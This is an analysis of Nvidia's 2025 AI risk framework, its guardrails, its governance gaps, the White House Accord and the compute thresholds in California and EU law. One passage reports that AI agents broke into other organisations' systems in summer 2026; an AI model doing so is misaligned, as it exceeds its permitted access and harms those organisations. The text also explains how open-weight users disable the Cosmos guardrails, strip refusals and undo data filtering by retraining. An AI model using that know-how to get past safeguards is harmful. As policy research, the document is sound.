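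The score of 0% for frequency may be slightly harsh. Simkin and colleagues say that stress-testing should happen relatively often during development, and the reviewers themselves write that this deserves partial credit. Raising the score to 10% would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to Nvidia's overall score. Naver, which came eleventh overall, scored 90% here because it promises to evaluate frontier models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, whichever comes first. Nvidia could easily make a similar promise, since its NeMo Evaluator software can already run benchmarks automatically on each new version of a model.

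The 7% for open-ended red-teaming combines 10% for Nvidia's internal work, which counts for 70% of the score, with zero for involving outsiders.

Nvidia, like any company, may test more than its framework promises. xAI also scored zero for elicitation, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company had published Grok 4's results on several biology, chemistry and cyber tests.

One advantage of Nvidia's open weights is that outside researchers can test Nemotron without asking permission, as the *EvoSafeHarness* results show. They can also remove its refusals or fine-tune it in ways that a hosted service would not allow. But they usually get the weights on release day, too late for their findings to prevent the release. Nvidia could give a few trusted testers the weights a month or two earlier and agree to publish what they find.

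## Video, biology, robotics and driving models

Nvidia's procedure covers its open models for video, biology, robots and vehicles as well as Nemotron. Testing is easier when a model does one job in one place. For example, engineers can test whether a robot arm that folds laundry drops towels or hits workers. Much of Nvidia's method comes from product safety, so it works best for a complete robot or car and much less well for a biological design model, where the main danger is deliberate misuse.

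### Cosmos and its five checks

Cosmos is a family of world models, which generate video of how a physical scene might develop. Developers use it to make training material for robots and cars, since filming many real near-collisions would be slow and dangerous. Nvidia's *LLM Info* lists three sizes of Cosmos 3, from May 2026, with 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. The models also handle text, images and sound, and can output movements for a robot or vehicle. Nvidia has since added Cosmos 3.5, which Briski announced in October.

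Simkin and colleagues use Cosmos to illustrate guardrails that run before and after generation. Nvidia gives more detail in its online catalogue, under NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*:

1. A blocklist filter reduces each word of the prompt to its root form and rejects the whole prompt if it finds a banned word.
2. The Aegis guard model, in its stricter Defensive variant, looks for harmful requests that contain no banned words.
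3. Another model rewrites the prompt, adding detail and steering it away from objectionable meanings.
4. After generation, a classifier blocks unsafe video.
5. A face detector pixelates any face larger than 20 by 20 pixels.

Face blurring probably does the most against disinformation, because a fake video of a politician is of little use without the politician's face. Rewriting is an odder safeguard, since a model that adds detail can also add something harmful. Nvidia's red team tests for this separately, and also checks whether harmless prompts accidentally produce unsafe videos. The team had labelled more than 10,000 prompt-video pairs when Nvidia wrote its description, but Nvidia does not report how many harmful videos got past the checks.

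Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out all five. NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail*, the documentation for an earlier version, said that the guardrail "cannot be disabled". That was probably never true for a determined user, who could run the weights with other software. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's *Cosmos*, the guide to the code, describes the guardrail as a separate download and gives a setting that disables it for one request or for a whole server. Prompt rewriting is now a separate step that the model card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), recommends for better quality.

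Developers may have legitimate reasons to disable the guardrail. A carmaker may need footage of a child running into the road, which a violence filter could block. Blurred faces are also poor training data for a car that has to detect where pedestrians are looking.

Nvidia has also given up a legal deterrent against disabling guardrails. Earlier Cosmos models came under Nvidia's Open Model License, which has a clause against it, but Cosmos 3 has a new licence, OpenMDW-1.1. Its drafters explained in the Open Source Initiative's *For Approval* thread that it lets people distribute the model as long as they keep the licence text and notices. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* mentions a clause that ends the rights of anyone who starts a patent lawsuit over the model, but no condition about guardrails. Nvidia's catalogue still quotes the old guardrail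 clause, so the company's own pages are inconsistent.

Nvidia also plans to use OpenMDW for future GR00T and Nemotron releases, according to the Linux Foundation.

None of the five checks tests for unrealistic physics, which may be the most important fault in a model used to train robots. In the Cosmos 3 model card, Nvidia warns that the model only approximates physical laws, that objects may vanish or collide unrealistically, and that users should not treat its outputs as "safety-certified decision making". A robot trained on videos in which cups never slip might hold a real cup too loosely. Nvidia removes physically implausible movements and unsafe control sequences from the training data, and this protection remains in the downloaded model. Nvidia leaves testing of the finished robot, following the V-model, to whoever builds it.

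### Evo 2 and the viruses left out of its training data

Evo 2 is a DNA model trained to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. It can estimate the effects of a mutation or write new sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that the training data contained 9 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA.

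Nvidia developed the model with Arc Institute, the Californian research organisation that led the project. Arc's post *Evo 2* describes how scientists from both organisations brought together collaborators from several universities. Drug Discovery News reported that the team published the weights, code and training data, and integrated the model into BioNeMo, Nvidia's software for biological research. Simkin and colleagues do not say whether a model that Nvidia develops with a partner must go through its risk procedure.

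The developers trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants), but kept those of viruses that infect only bacteria. Because anyone can download the model, they wanted it to be bad at helping someone design a dangerous virus. NVIDIA lists the exclusion as the safety measure for both Evo 2 and its predecessor.

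The developers' own tests suggest that the exclusion worked on the model as released. The model did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. When testers tried to make it produce harmful viral proteins, the team described the results as "effectively random", ScienceBlog reported. This is better evidence than Nvidia has published about weapons risks from Nemotron, because the developers named a specific danger, acted against it and checked the result.

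It is less clear how long the protection lasts once other people can retrain the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied a related family of models that learn from proteins. They trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data to measure the effect of filtering.

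Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the unfiltered models improved steadily with size. The filtered models improved only about 36% as much on viral proteins, with a wide margin of error, but 99% as much on other proteins, so filtering would barely affect researchers who work on those.

However, further training on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance with modest resources, even in the largest model. The effect was also uneven across virus families. In the largest model, the researchers could be confident of a loss on the mutation test for only one family, so a good average result could hide large gaps.

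Evo 2 is bigger and learns from DNA, so these results may not transfer exactly. Still, Maiwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, which could serve harmful as well as beneficial research. They also note that data filtering has so far proved the hardest safeguard to undo in open-weight models. Filtering is worth doing, but it mostly stops people who lack the skill or data to reverse it.

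### Does molecule discovery belong at MR3?

Nvidia publishes other biological models through BioNeMo. RFD4-Proteina, which Nvidia developed with the University of Washington's Baker Lab, designs new proteins. According to Briski, it was about 13 times as fast as RFdiffusion3, another design model, in one benchmark. In December 2026, Nvidia added CodonFM 5B, which it recommends for designing treatments.

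A typical model of this kind would be rated MR3. It scores 3 for healthcare, 3 for molecule discovery and 1 for autonomy if people use it through an inference API. At MR3, engineers document their work but don't need senior approval to release the model. The published rules require a complete Detailed Risk Assessment (DRA) only at MR4 and above.

This is reasonable for much of the field. Suppose a model ranks possible painkillers by how well they dissolve. If it makes a mistake, chemists will probably notice in the laboratory, long before a patient takes the drug. Nvidia's ethics committee would waste its time reviewing every such tool.

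But "molecule discovery" also covers models that can design biological molecules nobody has made before. Laboratory checks that catch honest mistakes do not stop someone who wants a harmful result. Biometric identification scores 4, so a system that recognises employees' faces at an office door needs approval from a business unit leader, while a model with some relevance to biological weapons may not need it.

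The framework's list of frontier hazards includes chemical and biological weapons, but Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as general-purpose, so a specialised biology model falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is. The use row doesn't cover this risk either. Its score of 4 for defence depends on what Nvidia intends the model for, so it wouldn't apply to a medical model that someone else used to develop a weapon.

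Nvidia should rate any model that could help design toxins or disease-causing organisms at MR4 or higher. One practical test would be whether the developers thought they had to withhold training data for safety. If they did, someone outside the engineering team should check that the exclusion worked before approving the release. Nvidia could not use the exclusion to justify an MR3 rating, because under its own rule ordinary mitigations cannot lower the initial level.

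### Robots that act in a known place

GR00T 2 is an open model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Nvidia built it on Cosmos and trained it partly on 100,000 hours of first-person video, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). Its average success rate across 50 tasks was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five.

A 95% success rate is impressive for research but low for a factory. If a job had ten steps and each succeeded independently 95% of the time, the robot would complete only about 60% of jobs without an error (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The success rate also doesn't measure safety, because it counts dropping a towel and breaking someone's wrist equally as failures.

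The DRA can handle that difference once the robot has a specific workplace. The company Nexuni is testing GR00T 2 for handling laundry. Its operational design domain (ODD) could specify the fabrics, the lighting, the reach of the arm and how close people may come. Suppose staff then score the hazard that the arm strikes a worker, using these invented ratings:

- With no controls, the hazard has medium probability and is permanent, instantaneous, easy to detect and uniform: 3 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 1) = 18.
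- A light barrier that stops the arm when someone comes near makes the hazard very unlikely: 1 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 1) = 6.
- A speed limit on the arm also slows the onset from instantaneous to rapid: 1 × (2 + 1) × (0.5 + 1) = 4.5.

Engineers can test each of these claims. For example, if they pushed a dummy through the barrier 1,000 times and the arm stopped every time, they could be 95% confident that the barrier fails in less than about 0.3% of such cases. The formula doesn't count victims, but that matters less here because one arm can hurt only the people within its reach.

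Nvidia can't do this assessment for the downloadable model. GR00T 2 can transfer skills between different robot bodies, and its users include Foxconn, which is applying it to server manufacturing. Nvidia does not know every factory's layout, so each company has to write its own ODD and test its own controls. Docca explains that AI agents can also use GR00T 2 to run several skills in sequence and recover from errors. That could help with the ten-step job, but the company would have more sequences to test.

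### Driving and the Halos safety system

Nvidia's safety work is most developed in driving. Alpamayo 2 Edge, an open model that Nvidia also built on Cosmos, runs on a computer inside the car, where it interprets the road and plans the car's movements. In March 2025, Nvidia announced Halos, which combines the company's driving hardware, software and safety research.

According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, engineers start with a hazard and set a safety goal for it. For example, if the hazard is a car braking hard on an empty motorway, the goal might be that it never does so without an obstacle ahead. They rate the goal from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D requiring the most rigorous protection. They then turn the goal into detailed hardware and software requirements, and test the results from the smallest components up to the whole system. This is the same V-model as in the DRA,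 but here the rating determines how strong the safeguards must be.

The ratings come from ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics. They depend on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and whether a driver could prevent the harm. Nvidia's 1-to-64 formula leaves out the first and last of these, although the company's car engineers have worked with them for years. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. Many AI model failures are of this kind.

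Nvidia designs the system to hand control to the driver if the car leaves its ODD, for example when heavy rain interferes with the sensors. If the danger is serious, the car is meant to come to a safe stop instead. The car must therefore be able to detect when it has left the conditions it was tested for.

The German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Nvidia's DriveOS 6.0 operating system at ASIL D, and TÜV Rheinland assessed Nvidia's driving software against United Nations safety requirements. Nvidia also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects its partners' systems, but those inspections are weaker evidence than the outside checks because Nvidia sells the platform the partners use. Nvidia does not promise any outside verification of its frontier safeguards.

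These certificates cover an operating system, chips and development processes. They do not prove that a particular AI model drives well, which is harder to show for newer models. Older systems had separate modules for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning a route, and engineers could write requirements for each. Nvidia is moving towards "end-to-end" driving, in which one model turns sensor data into a planned path. This leaves fewer intermediate parts to test, so testing relies more on trials of the whole car, in simulation and on roads with a trained safety driver.

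Nvidia now offers versions of Cosmos for testing driving behaviour in simulation, which could help with rare and dangerous situations. But if Cosmos simulates a collision inaccurately, an unsafe car could pass the test, so engineers need to compare its simulations with real measurements first.

### Why the method transfers poorly to language models

Even with these difficulties, a carmaker has several advantages over someone assessing a downloadable Nemotron.

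| | Driverless car | Downloaded language model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Particular roads, speeds and weather | Whatever the user chooses |
| Main danger | Accidents that almost nobody wants | Accidents and deliberate misuse |
| Outside the tested conditions | The car can hand over control or stop | The model usually continues to answer |
| Test of the complete system | The carmaker and its suppliers, before sale | Whoever builds a product with it, if anyone |
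| Correction of a fault | The carmaker can send an update | Existing copies stay as they are |

Deliberate misuse is the most important difference. ISO 21448 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver who stops watching the road, but that driver does not want to crash and will usually respond to an alarm. Someone who retrains a model to help with a weapon will remove the safeguards meant to prevent it.

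Nvidia's physical models are also becoming more general, which weakens their advantage. In its December announcement, Nvidia offered Alpamayo 2 Edge for farming, construction and mining vehicles, and for humanoid and four-legged robots. If Nvidia reassessed the model, the use score would stay at 3 for a robot and could fall to 2 for a tractor, because agriculture scores lower than transportation. A mine has no lane markings or traffic lights, so its operator would need a new ODD and new tests before relying on a model trained to drive on public roads.

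## Who can approve or stop a release, inside Nvidia and outside it

The risk level that Nvidia's staff assign to a model determines who has to approve its release. Engineers can release a model that counts a shop's stock by themselves, but a model with undefined capabilities needs a committee's approval. Simkin and colleagues explain fairly clearly who approves each kind of release, but they are much vaguer about who can refuse one. Outside checks could partly make up for this. The accord Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026 includes audits, and the company may also have duties under the AI laws of California and the European Union.

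### The approval ladder

| Level | Who acts | What they do | What Nvidia leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 and MR2 | Engineering team | Documents evaluation results | Whether anyone else reads them |
| MR3 | Engineering team | Documents results and mitigations, with periodic reviews | Who carries out the reviews, and how often |
| MR4 | Business unit leader | Approves the product once the Detailed Risk Assessment (DRA) is complete | What should lead the leader to refuse |
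| MR5 | Independent committee, "e.g. NVIDIA's AI ethics committee" | Approves the DRA | Who then approves the release |

The approval requirements for the top two levels, MR4 and MR5, may differ. In an example about a product that moves from transportation to defence, Simkin and colleagues say that an MR4 product needs the leader's approval before release. For MR5, they say only that the committee approves the risk assessment. Read literally, this means that someone must approve the risk assessment for Nvidia's riskiest models, but nobody has to approve their release.

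Nvidia presumably doesn't mean this, and an MR5 model probably needs approval from both the committee and the business unit leader. But approving an assessment is different from approving a release. The committee could approve the assessment of an alarming model because staff had followed the procedure and described the model accurately, then leave the decision to publish to the people who built it.

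Requiring more senior approval at higher risk levels makes sense for a company with as many products as Nvidia, since a committee that reviewed every stock-counting system would have little time for anything else. The weak point is the first step, assigning the MR level, because Simkin and colleagues do not say who checks it. An engineering team that rates its own model MR3 may also be deciding that nobody senior has to look at it. This matters because an assessor could defend any level from MR2 to MR5 for a general language model like Nemotron. Nvidia could fix this with little effort by having someone outside the team confirm the level of every general-purpose model.

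If a later assessment raises a product's level, Nvidia applies the stricter rules before it releases the latest version. Simkin and colleagues do not require staff to withdraw the version customers already have while the leader or committee decides. Nvidia could easily add such a rule for hosted products, but withdrawing a model would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

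### When the approver also answers for sales

A business unit leader is normally responsible for the unit's revenue as well as its products. This creates a conflict of interest at MR4, because the person who decides whether a product is safe enough is also responsible for any revenue lost to a delay.

Suppose a leader has to choose between releasing a model on time and testing it for two more months. In this invented example, the delay would cost the unit $20 million in lost business, while releasing now carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs other people $50 billion. The tests would prevent that attack, avoiding an expected $50 million in harm, so the delay is worth it for society as a whole. But the $20 million would certainly appear in the unit's accounts, while the $50 billion loss would probably never happen and would fall mostly on strangers if it did.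 A leader who always chose to release would see no disaster 999 times out of 1,000, and each uneventful release would make the next delay harder to justify.

The conflict is unusual for Nemotron because Nvidia gives the models away. Nvidia makes most of its money from hardware, and a popular open model gives people another reason to buy that hardware, so Nvidia benefits most when as many people as possible use the model. A company that sells access to a closed model can respond to a worrying test result by restricting the service and still charge for it. If Nvidia withheld a Nemotron model's weights, it would lose much of its reason for making the model.

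There is still a good case for involving the business unit leader, who knows the product, controls the budget for fixing it, and will have to explain any accident. Banks and other heavily regulated companies often use the "three lines of defence", in which business units are responsible for the risks they create, a separate risk department challenges their decisions, and internal auditors check the work of both. Simkin and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that applies this model to frontier AI companies.

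Under that model, the process begins with the leader's approval. Nvidia has risk teams that could challenge that decision, but its framework includes no internal audit, and at MR4 it requires only the leader's approval.

### The ethics committee

Simkin and colleagues mention Nvidia's AI ethics committee once, as one example of an independent committee that would satisfy the rule. They do not say who its members are, who appoints them, how they reach decisions, or whether they can reject an assessment or only send it back for more work.

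They also do not say what the committee is independent of. It could consist of Nvidia employees who have no part in the product they review. That would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but the members could still own Nvidia shares and have the same chief executive as the product team, so the committee would be less independent than most readers would expect.

US rules on medical and other research with human subjects show what a fuller description could include. A review board must have at least five members, including one with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest cannot take part in the review. The board can suspend or end research it has already approved. Nvidia could adopt the rules on membership and conflicts of interest without much trouble. The power to suspend or end approved work would have little effect on an open model, because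 the committee's decision is practically irreversible once people have the weights. This is a strong reason to include at least one outsider in that decision.

The committee also needs the right expertise. Nvidia derives its Trustworthy AI principles from human rights and law. Specialists in those fields may be very good at judging a biased hiring tool, but they would need help from biologists or chemists to judge whether a model could guide someone through making a weapon.

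If staff applied the table in Nvidia's preliminary assessment as written, the committee could also spend much of its time on products that pose no serious danger. More than a third of the possible score combinations lead to MR5, including the one for an autonomous camera at a shop door.

Nvidia could publish a short annual record of how many MR5 assessments the committee considered, how many it sent back, and how many products it stopped. Customers and reviewers could then ask about specific results. For example, if the committee approved forty out of forty, that might mean that product teams prepare well or that the committee never refuses.

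### The power to intervene and the promise to pause

Nvidia also has separate risk teams with the "authority and expertise to intervene" in development timelines, launch decisions and strategic planning, according to Simkin and colleagues. This is one of the better commitments in the document because it involves people outside the product team while they can still change the outcome.

However, "intervene" could mean anything from asking a question to vetoing a launch. Suppose that two weeks before a major conference, a risk team removes the refusals from a new Nemotron model and finds that it gives useful help with attacks on industrial equipment. The team wants two more months of testing, but the business unit leader wants to launch. If the model is MR4, the leader can approve it and the risk team can intervene. Someone above them would have to settle the disagreement, but Simkin and colleagues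 do not say who. This problem is common. Stelling and colleagues found that most frontier safety frameworks use discretionary language for decisions like pausing, and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto.

Nvidia says its governance approach includes "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but it doesn't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Simkin and colleagues also don't explain whether a pause would stop all work on a model or only further training, or who could end it.

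This sentence also doesn't mention release, which is the more important decision for an open model. A promise to delay publication would protect the public more than a promise to pause training, and it would cost Nvidia less. If Nvidia pauses training, it has to leave expensive computers idle or reassign them, whereas if it delays publication, the finished model stays on its servers and the company loses time and some commercial advantage.

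A usable rule could be short. Nvidia could promise not to publish a model if a version with its refusals removed improves novices' performance on a harmless stand-in for weapons work by more than a stated amount. The head of the risk team would decide, and only a board committee could reverse the decision. Outsiders could then ask whether Nvidia ran the test, what it found, and who acted on the result.

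Nvidia could set a fixed trigger for known dangers and keep its discretion for everything else. Simkin and colleagues would probably object to any fixed rule, since they call rigid, one-size-fits-all frameworks impractical for a company that develops so many kinds of model. They have a point, and a model could also become dangerous in a way that nobody had thought to test. But if Nvidia relies on discretion alone, safety depends on whether somebody is willing to stop a launch that coworkers have spent a year on, without a written rule to support the decision.

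The framework has some sensible ways to find and report problems. Staff review models and interview engineers, whose intuitions may reveal early signs of danger that formal evaluations miss. An engineer who has spent months with a model may well notice strange behaviour before a benchmark detects it. Nvidia also promises training, open discussion of ethical questions, and regular channels through which employees can inform the people responsible.

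These channels would work better if the people who use them had some protection. Simkin and colleagues do not promise employees anonymity, or protection from retaliation if they go over a manager's head. An engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe may not say so in an interview if her manager is pressing for it.

For incidents after release, Nvidia promises response protocols, ways to share information with the authorities, and regular safety drills. In a drill, staff rehearse responding to a fast-moving emergency, which should shorten a real one. They could practise blocking users or restoring an earlier version if the model is hosted, but for an open model they could mostly practise warning people.

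### SaferAI's governance scores

Stelling and colleagues, who graded the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, gave Nvidia 23% for governance, slightly above the median of 20%. The separate scores vary much more than that total suggests:

| Criterion | Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Procedures for escalating incidents | 75% |
| Risk culture | 75% |
| Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 50% |
| Risk committee at management level | 0% |
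| Executive risk officer | 0% |
| Audit | 0% |
| Board oversight | 0% |

Nvidia scored well for describing how staff should behave and what they should do in an emergency, but it scored zero for the people and bodies that could overrule a business unit. Its 50% for go/no-go decisions seems fair, presumably because the approval ladder names approvers but gives them no grounds for refusing a release. Its promise to pause scored 25%.

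The 75% score for risk culture is probably too high as a measure of how Nvidia works, though it may be fair as a grade for the text. Any company can easily promise open dialogue, and the promise does not show an outsider whether people speak freely in meetings. An audit is more convincing evidence because the company has to pay for it, give someone access, and accept a written result it may not like.

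MR5 models need a committee's approval, yet Nvidia gets a zero for a management risk committee. This is probably because an ethics committee considers individual products when they reach it, while a management risk committee oversees risks across the whole company. The vague "e.g." in Nvidia's text may also have contributed to the zero.

Many competitors have the same weaknesses. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% as the only company to describe such a position in detail, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues warn that these gaps matter more as models become more capable and competition intensifies, because in other high-risk industries such oversight helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

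These are also some of the easiest gaps to close. The best practice among the twelve is 55 percentage points above the median for governance, but only 22 points above it for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas parts of risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. For example, companies have known how to appoint a risk officer for decades, but nobody knows exactly how to estimate the chance that a model will help with a bioweapon.

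The Emirati company G42 explains more clearly who is in charge. Its framework sets up a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board oversees the company's frontier models, reviews risk assessments, investigates possible breaches of the framework, and reports serious ones to executive leadership.

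None of those four jobs normally involves running a product line, so G42's arrangement avoids the conflict that Nvidia has at MR4. The members are still senior G42 employees, so they are independent of sales but not of the company. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which unsurprisingly fits SaferAI's criteria. G42's arrangement is still better than Nvidia's because, if G42 releases a dangerous model, it is clear which four people should have stopped it.

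### What Nvidia agreed to at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Jensen Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Nvidia. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also signed it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits.

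The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, and this table shows them alongside Nvidia's own framework from 2025.

| Layer of the Accord | Deadline | Nvidia's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Each team chooses its own controls, with no stated minimum |
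| Internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 | Separate risk teams with authority to intervene |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work | None |
| Independent committee of the board | The company will "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | None |

The last two rows would address audit and board oversight, two of the four criteria on which SaferAI gave Nvidia zero. Nvidia could do this without much difficulty because, as a Nasdaq-listed company, it must already have an audit committee of independent directors. The board could give that committee the job or set up another one.

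The Accord is voluntary. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. At the signing, Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The task force that set the deadlines is a government body chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

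Public deadlines still put some pressure on Nvidia. If it has no auditor on 1 January 2027, journalists and officials will be able to tell that it missed a specific commitment, whereas they could not tell whether it had broken a promise to pause "when necessary". A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists Nvidia among the companies at the December meeting but names no auditor for any of them.

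### Which Nvidia models the auditor would examine

The Accord applies to frontier models, and Nvidia wrote in 2025 that it was not developing any. By signing, it appears to have accepted that at least some of its current or planned models count. But if it still defines a frontier model as one that exceeds every other model in existence, the auditor might have nothing to examine. Nvidia should therefore publish a list of the models it considers covered. Nemotron 3 Ultra and the coming Nemotron 4 would be the obvious first candidates.

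The audit could also be too narrow. The Accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for independent assessments of whether the controls "are operating as intended", which an auditor can judge only by knowing what Nvidia intends. Under the 2025 framework, an MR5 model needs a completed assessment and a committee's approval. The auditor could confirm both and report that the controls work, even if the committee approved a model it should have rejected.

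The minimum standards due in January could solve this problem if they include measurable limits. For example, they might require testers to remove a model's refusals before measuring its abilities, and state which results would prevent publication. If they only describe a process, the audit will only check that process.

The timing is also a little awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, and no date is set for the auditors' findings. Nvidia expects to release the first Nemotron 4 model in early 2027. It could meet every deadline announced so far and still publish the weights before an auditor had reported on anything. A late audit could lead to better filters for a hosted model, but for an open one it could only improve the next release.

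The Accord's first layer includes a commitment, quoted by Free Press Journal, to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The wording is evidently a response to the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents from several of the signatories broke into other organisations' systems. Nvidia's list of frontier hazards does not include this danger, and the company now needs to add it.

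Nvidia cannot fully keep this promise for an open model. It can train Nemotron to respect limits and test how the model behaves as an agent, but the Accord also covers monitoring during deployment, and Nemotron mostly runs on other people's computers. An auditor would have to report that these controls end when someone downloads the weights.

### Who could audit Nvidia

The choice of auditor may matter as much as the audit's terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore make the same promise and get audits of very different quality. The criticism is correct, although Desai has a commercial interest in stricter standards because Schellman sells accredited AI assessments.

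One of Desai's examples is a firm whose objectivity is open to question because it helped design the safeguards it is reviewing. Scale AI has published some of the most useful safety results for Nemotron, but it would have this conflict as a reviewer because it also trains Nemotron models to be safer. An evaluator that has only reviewed Nvidia from outside would be a better choice.

Desai also warns that readers can mistake a favourable result from a narrow audit for a wider endorsement. With Nvidia's products, this could easily happen even if nobody meant to mislead. An auditor could inspect the web service where people try Nemotron, find that its filters and request limits work well, and write an accurate report. Readers would learn almost nothing from it about the downloadable version of the same model, and still less about the base model, which Nvidia publishes without refusal training.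 Nvidia should make sure the audit covers the files it releases.

The Accord allows either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", and Desai argues that the work needs both kinds of skill. Auditors know how to check whether a committee met, saw the evidence and had the power to refuse, while technical evaluators know how to find out what a model can do. If Nvidia could hire only one, the evaluator would probably be more useful for Nemotron, because the worst outcome is a dangerous ability that nobody noticed. But an evaluator who finds such an ability also needs a contract that allows an unfavourable report and a board committee that will read it.

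### Whether California's SB 53 applies to Nvidia

Nvidia easily meets SB 53's revenue test, so the law applies if the company has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The usual estimate gives these results for the two Nemotron models with the largest known totals:

| Model | Calculation | Operations | Share of EU threshold (10²⁵) | Share of California threshold (10²⁶) |
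|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 6 × 3.4 × 10¹¹ × 9 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 184% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6 × 5.5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹³ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% | 7% |

Nemotron 3.5 Super is newer than both but needed much less training compute. Even if its predecessor had trained on 30 trillion tokens, 50% more than Ultra, the total would be only about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

None of these models comes close to California's threshold. Nvidia would have had to train Ultra on about 300 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as it used, to reach 10²⁶ operations. The estimate leaves out some later training that SB 53 also counts, but that training could not plausibly make up a fifteenfold difference. Nvidia is therefore probably not a frontier developer under SB 53, unless it has trained or begun training a far larger model.

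That could change quickly, because the law applies as soon as a developer starts training a large enough model. Nvidia has better access to hardware than almost anyone. A cluster of 100,000 of its H100 processors, an older type, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month if each ran at 40% of its top speed.

If SB 53 did apply, Nvidia would have to describe its governance practices and its use of outside assessors in a published framework. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Employees would need an anonymous way to raise concerns, which Nvidia's current framework lacks. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company of Nvidia's size. It equals about four minutes of revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and revenue has grown since.

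### What the EU AI Act requires of Nvidia

The EU's AI Act applies to Nvidia because the company offers general-purpose models to people in Europe. Giving them away does not exempt it. Developers of open-source models still need a policy for respecting EU copyright law and must publish a summary of their training data, although they can skip some of the technical documentation. The much heavier duties, which include evaluating models, reducing severe risks and reporting serious incidents, apply only to models with systemic risk, whether or not their weights are open.

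The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Nemotron-4 340B exceeds that threshold. Nvidia released the model in June 2024, before these rules took effect, so it has until August 2027 to comply. It can also try to persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. That should be fairly easy to argue, since much smaller models now outperform it.

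Ultra is closer to the Act's threshold and probably stayed below it, but the margin is too narrow to be sure. The Act counts computation for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as for the main training run, and Ultra has room for another 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations before it reaches the threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model of Ultra's size would use up that room by generating about 31 trillion tokens of synthetic data, roughly one and a half times the 20 trillion tokens in Ultra's training run. In reinforcement learning, where the model also trains on the text it generates, about 8 trillion tokens would be enough, or 40% of the training run. Nvidia could settle the question by publishing its own total.

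Nemotron 4 may well cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters and the same amount of training text as Ultra would need 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable or influential.

Nvidia's largest Llama-based Nemotron, with 253 billion parameters, began as a Meta model that took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes over the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. That threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations here, twice what Nvidia used for Ultra's entire main training run. Nvidia almost certainly used far less to modify Meta's model, so the systemic-risk duties for it should remain with Meta.

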